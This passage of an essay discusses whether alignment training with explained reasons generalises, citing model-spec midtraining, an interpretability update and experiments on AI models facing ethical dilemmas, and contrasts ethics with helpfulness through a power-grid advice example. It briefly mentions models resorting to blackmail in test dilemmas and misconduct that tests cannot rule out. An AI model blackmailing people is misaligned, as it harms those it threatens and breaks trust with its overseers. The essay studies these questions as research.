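Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models trained on identical examples can learn different values, depending on which statement of principles their earlier training material discussed. The examples fitted more than one rule, as they did for Wittgenstein's pupil, and the earlier training determined which rule each model learned.

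All of this is still imitation in the technical sense. The model learned both the advice and the documents by predicting each word, and the answers with good reasons went through the same training as the answers with poor ones. The difference was that the material the model imitated now included what the right action depended on.

### From ethics to helpfulness

Seven months later, Anthropic was less encouraging about how well such training generalises. Writing for the company's team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, quoted in *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026), calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment.

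The two findings from Anthropic can both be true. Lindsey describes how the training usually turns out, while Kutasov and colleagues report the best of many attempts, on older models. Several of those attempts generalised poorly, and Kutasov and colleagues say that their tests cannot rule out misconduct in situations nobody has tried. Good reasons make a lesson more likely to carry over, but a developer can't assume that it has.

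The experiments provide less evidence about helpfulness than about ethics. Blackmail is wrong whatever the principal wants, so a model could get a perfect score by learning never to threaten anyone. But a helper has to do different things for different people. To test that, researchers would need pairs of cases like the two requests for scissors, and these experiments had none.

The advice itself comes closer to ordinary help. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid says that automatic defences need a person's approval to affect more than 10 per cent of the network, and asks whether to raise the limit to 20 or 25 per cent. The assistant declines to name a figure because it lacks the necessary details about the grid. It asks what caused an earlier accident and suggests letting the system act alone only where the effects are small and easy to reverse. The assistant seems to judge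 well what it doesn't know. But Kutasov and colleagues measured whether such examples made a model behave better when it faced dilemmas itself, not whether they made its advice more useful to engineers.

Reasons probably help teach helpfulness, since a learner learns more from a tactful letter when it comes with a note saying "I kept it short because he is ill". But accurate notes are hard to get. Experts may not notice what they do, like the retired surgical teams, or may give the wrong reason, like the laboratory that asked for precisely machined electrodes.

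A model could propose the reasons instead, as GPT-4o did when it worked out guidance from tutors' replies, and the experts could say which reasons seem right. But the laser builders would probably have approved of a note about precise electrodes. An engineer would still need to test each reason on a case where following it makes a difference, as the American laboratory did when it used banister rail.
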